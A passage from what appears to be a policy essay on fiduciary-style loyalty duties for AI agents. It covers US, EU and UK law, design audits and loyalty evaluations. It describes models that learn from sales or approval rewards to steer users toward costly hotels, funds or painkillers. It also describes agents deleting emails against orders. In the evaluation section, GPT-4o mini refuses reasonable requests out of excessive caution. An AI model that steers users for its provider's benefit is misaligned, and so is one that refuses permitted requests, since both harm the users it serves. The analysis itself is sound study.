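Marks thinks courts can begin this work without new legislation. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), an August policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that a statute or regulation is necessary. Its argument relies on agency law, under which someone is an agent only if the person they act for controls them, and users do not control AI companies. A fiduciary relationship can also arise without agency, so this argument does not rule out the approach Marks prefers. But the Fifth Circuit's 2018 decision on brokers shows that a court may treat a transaction as an ordinary sale even when the customer regards the seller as a trusted adviser.

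The brief concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as booking a hotel instead of only answering questions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose a duty of loyalty on the developer and the deployer, but not on the software, which is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Covering both companies matters when a model learns a bias in training, because the deployer usually chooses the sponsors and the developer usually chooses the training reward.

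They list four obligations. The table shows how each applies to an agent that keeps booking the same expensive hotel, either because the hotel pays a commission or because the developer rewarded the model for completed bookings.

| Obligation | The hotel pays a commission | The model learned to favor the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent | Applies | Nothing to disclose if the hotel pays nobody |
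| Do not steer users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests | Applies | Applies only if the hotel happens to be a partner |
| Use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent | Restricts advertising and the sale of data | Restricts training on users' bookings |
| Obtain consent before certain high-stakes actions | The user can refuse | The user can refuse, but may not know why the agent chose the hotel |

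The limit on data restricts training the most, because Genasci Smith and colleagues count model training among the uses that need informed consent. A user could refuse to let the developer train on her bookings, but if she agreed, her consent would rarely be well informed. The limit also wouldn't affect a model trained on simulated customers, such as the sales models in *Moloch's Bargain*. The general duty to act in the user's best interests, which underlies the four obligations, could cover both hotels if courts read it broadly.

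Genasci Smith and colleagues would limit the duty to cases where an agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and they suggest starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. The duty would cover a program that buys Fund B for a client, but it might not cover a chatbot that persuades her to buy Fund B herself, although she would lose the same $49,000.

They accept that disclosure has some value, but think it works only for consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate it and can go elsewhere. A user may never see the options an agent rejected. Amazon's shopping agent, for instance, can recommend products and buy from competing sites, but Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. An agent may also accept a website's terms without showing them to the user.

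Private lawsuits would not fill the gap, because users rarely discover the steering and lose little each time. If an agent adds $40 to each of a million hotel bookings, users lose $40 million in total, but each has little reason to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions. Reporting would help less with an agent that books slightly worse hotels than with one that deletes someone's emails against orders, because somebody has to notice the pattern of worse bookings before the company can report it.

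### The AI AGENT Act

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let users use their own AI agents to shop or manage their accounts. In return, the companies that provide the agents would have to register with the FTC.

The draft forbids an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment. Read literally, this is an odd rule for software, which gains nothing from selling a hotel room, but a court might extend it to the company. The draft also forbids the agent from causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, whether or not anyone benefits. These two bans could cover a bias from training as well as one from a commission.

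A developer might argue that it could not have foreseen what its model would learn, as OpenAI could have done about the flattering update to GPT-4o. That argument weakens with each published experiment in which training on approval or sales produces the same kind of fault. Under the draft, a provider is also responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents. This suits a trained bias, because the same model makes the same kind of mistake for many users. But a developer that only licenses its model to the provider would not be covered.

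Users could not waive these duties by contract or by "any form of user consent". An investment adviser's client cannot consent to bad advice either, but can consent to the adviser's conflict of interest. The draft doesn't ban commissions, so an agent's provider could still earn one if the recommendation did the user no harm. But the provider could not use the user's data for advertising, profiling or any other secondary commercial purpose, even if the user agreed. This would probably stop a provider from training a sales model on its users' purchases.

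In setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. A fine of $100 per user would reach $10 million for 100,000 users, which raises the expected cost of violations even for a company that is rarely caught. Independent bodies could certify agents, and certification would create a presumption that the provider had complied. A certifier could not take most of its revenue from a single provider, but it could take a third from each of three, so it might still face pressure to please its clients, as an auditor does who wants to be rehired.

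Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. The draft requires real-time records of what an agent did, but a record that it booked a particular hotel doesn't show why, and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable explanation. She also points out that an agent often has to infer what the user wants, and that an honest mistake may be hard to distinguish from favoritism. Favoritism would be easier to detect across many bookings than in one. If 80 of an agent's 100 mistakes favored hotels that paid its provider, and those hotels were only half of the options, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A bias that benefits nobody is harder to detect this way, because the auditor doesn't know which hotels to count.

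Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake, such as booking a far more expensive room than the user expected when asked for "a good hotel in New York". The firm thinks the duties could push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. That would remove some of the providers' stakes in the outcome without banning them, although a provider paid by subscription would still want users to renew.

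Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was pending when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it. Warner's office said in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) that the bill would require agents to act in users' best interests. The duties in the June draft are less demanding, since an agent could avoid foreseeable harm and still pass over the best hotel.

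### Turning a duty into a design

If a law required loyalty, engineers would still have to work out what makes a system loyal. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) suggested that an AI assistant could be more loyal than a human professional because it presumably has no salary or pride. Training on outcomes weakens that argument, since a model rewarded for sales can learn to favor them without wanting anything. One of the paper's criteria addresses this problem by asking developers to show users or auditors the goals a system pursues. An auditor who learned that a model had earned one point for every purchase would know to check whether it oversells.

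Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a chatbot designed to seem like a trusted advisor should put the user's interests above keeping the user engaged. He answers the objection that a chatbot is only a tool by placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy it. He suggests that the chatbot could disclose a conflict at the top of its message. In the die-roll experiments, choosers felt the most pressure when the advisor disclosed the conflict in person, so putting the disclosure elsewhere on the screen might be safer, although people may feel less awkward about refusing a chatbot.

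Benthall and Shekman give the most detailed procedure, which has six steps for designing or auditing a system. The last column of the table shows these steps applied to the back-pain chatbot.

| Step | Question | For the back-pain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the system for, and which norms apply? | Helping people recover, under medical norms |
| Identification | Whose interests must it serve? | The patients' |
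| Assessment | How will the designer measure those interests? | By recovery after three months rather than approval after one week |
| Aggregation | How will the designer combine different people's interests? | So that a good average cannot hide serious harm to a few patients |
| Loyalty | Does the system pursue those interests? | Check whether it recommends painkillers when exercises would work better |
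| Care | Was the designer prudent and well informed? | Look for missing reports and other faults in the data |

The assessment step covers the reward itself, so this procedure can detect bias that doesn't come from a sponsor. Benthall and Shekman advise against letting a system keep learning its reward from its own operation, because the system may manipulate the people or data it learns from. In another of their examples, a social media company defends an addictive service by saying that engagement shows what users want. A court could hold the company to the standard of a prudent designer who knows the research on addiction, and find it negligent to have used engagement as a measure of users' interests.

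Even a designer with honest data has to decide how much the future counts. In reinforcement learning, developers often multiply each later reward by a discount factor, β, which is between 0 and 1. A reward one month away counts β times as much as one now, a reward two months away counts β² times as much, and so on. Suppose that 70 of 100 painkiller users feel better in the first month, compared with 30 of 100 who exercise, and that the figures are 40 and 60 in every later month. The total scores are

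painkillers: 70 + 40β/(1 − β)

exercises: 30 + 60β/(1 − β).

Exercises score higher than painkillers only if β is above 2/3. At β = 0.5, painkillers score 110 and exercises 90, while at β = 0.9, exercises score 570 and painkillers 430. A developer could therefore train the model to give worse long-term advice by leaving β at a bad default. Estimating β from users' choices might not help, because people tend to give too much weight to the near future. Benthall and Shekman cite a suggestion that a fiduciary may have to be more patient than the people it serves.

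They describe their procedure as at best necessary for compliance, and never sufficient. The procedure also depends on the designer wanting to follow it. A company that profits from painkillers can answer all six questions and still choose the one-week survey.

### What a test of loyalty can show

Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, proposes that companies accept specific duties by contract instead of waiting for legislation. Law firms' software suppliers often do this already, because it helps keep clients' communications confidential. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none that included a duty of loyalty. The terms placed most of the risk of relying on the answers on the user.

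To make such duties testable, Greenwood wrote 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. The tests used GPT-4o mini, a small older model from OpenAI, with its duties and spending limits in the system prompt. Another model judged the replies and passed those in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In one business scenario, a shop's policy allowed refunds for 30 days but state law required 60, and GPT-4o mini followed the law.

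The seven failures were all cases of excessive caution. In one, the model was asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth and replied that valuations were outside its authority. Refusing reasonable requests like this is unlikely to cheat anyone, but it makes an agent less useful.

The pass rates are weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because the program that checked for them found only three scenarios to score. The model passed all three, but a model that favored a commission half the time would also pass all three one time in eight. One of the passing replies, about televisions, did not explicitly disclose the affiliate relationship. The model also passed all 47 checks on whether it let the user confirm a purchase, but some of those scenarios involved no purchase. An earlier version of the software had counted scenarios with no conflict as passes, and Greenwood corrected this before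 the April tests.

Greenwood acknowledges that the tests don't check whether incentives from training would override the contract. A developer could check this by running the same scenarios, with the same contract in the prompt, before and after training a model on sales, but would need far more than three scenarios.

Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of MIT have set out a research agenda for financial advice. It includes normative frameworks, compliance modules, and rules that regulators help to design, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026). A compliance module might, for example, be a separate program that compares each recommended fund with cheaper ones holding the same shares. It could stop a model from recommending Fund B whether the model's preference for it came from a commission or from training. It would not help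 with a question such as whether to leave a job, because nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

### American law on deception and unfairness

Without a new statute, the FTC's main tool is its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant harm.

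Both tests could therefore cover a bias learned in training. Suppose a company advertises its adviser as "always on your side", but training on sales has made the model favor Fund B. The advertisement is false even if nobody at the company knew about the bias. Even if the company made no such promise, the FTC could argue that the practice is unfair, because users can't reasonably avoid a bias they can't see.

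So far, the FTC has mostly used these powers against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which it pursued in 2024 over claims about an AI lawyer. Genasci Smith and colleagues think an agent that favors its own company's products could support an unfairness claim, but the FTC has not made clear which practices would qualify. The FTC's endorsement guidelines also call for disclosure of connections that might affect an endorsement's credibility. In theory, the guidelines should apply to an agent's sponsored recommendations, but if a model favors a hotel that hasn't paid for the recommendation, there is no connection to disclose.

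Financial firms are also responsible for their software under the rules for brokers and investment advisers, although the SEC withdrew its proposal to make them check the software for conflicts. Greenwood notes that state laws on electronic transactions may also let a customer cancel a mistaken purchase if the software gave no chance to confirm or correct it. That would help someone whose agent orders ten televisions instead of one, but not a client who confirms the purchase of Fund B because she believes the advice.

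### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

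The ban in Article 5 applies whether distortion is a system's objective or only its effect. A developer can therefore break the law without meaning its chatbot to manipulate anyone, though it could argue that the word "purposefully" requires intent. This makes Article 5 better suited to a bias learned in training than either a rule about sponsors or Article 50, which requires only that users know they are talking to an AI. The ban would probably cover a therapy chatbot that had learned to identify dependent users and encourage their drug use.

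Most biased advice would probably not meet this standard. A traveler who pays an extra $700 for a sponsor's flight may not have suffered significant harm. The client who loses $49,000 on Fund B has a stronger claim to significant harm, but simply recommending the wrong fund may involve no manipulative technique. The payday loans in Wu and colleagues' experiment are a harder case, because the user was already in serious financial trouble. A regulator could argue that a chatbot promoting such loans exploits the user's economic situation.

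### Britain's Consumer Duty

British financial firms have a broader obligation under the FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023. They must act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and monitor the results. The Mills Review, an inquiry into AI in consumer finance that reported in July 2026, relies on this existing duty.

The Consumer Duty can cover a trained bias because it concerns what happens to customers and does not require a commission. If a bank's chatbot steered thousands of customers into expensive funds, the bank would have to find out and act, whether the cause was a payment or a badly chosen training reward. But customers may be satisfied with those funds for years, so a bank that monitored satisfaction instead of costs and returns could miss the problem its training had caused.

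The Consumer Duty applies only to firms within the FCA's licensing system, and general chatbots are outside it. The duty protects a saver who asks her bank's chatbot to choose between Fund A and Fund B. If she asks a general chatbot instead and then buys Fund B herself, the company behind that chatbot does not owe her the same duty.
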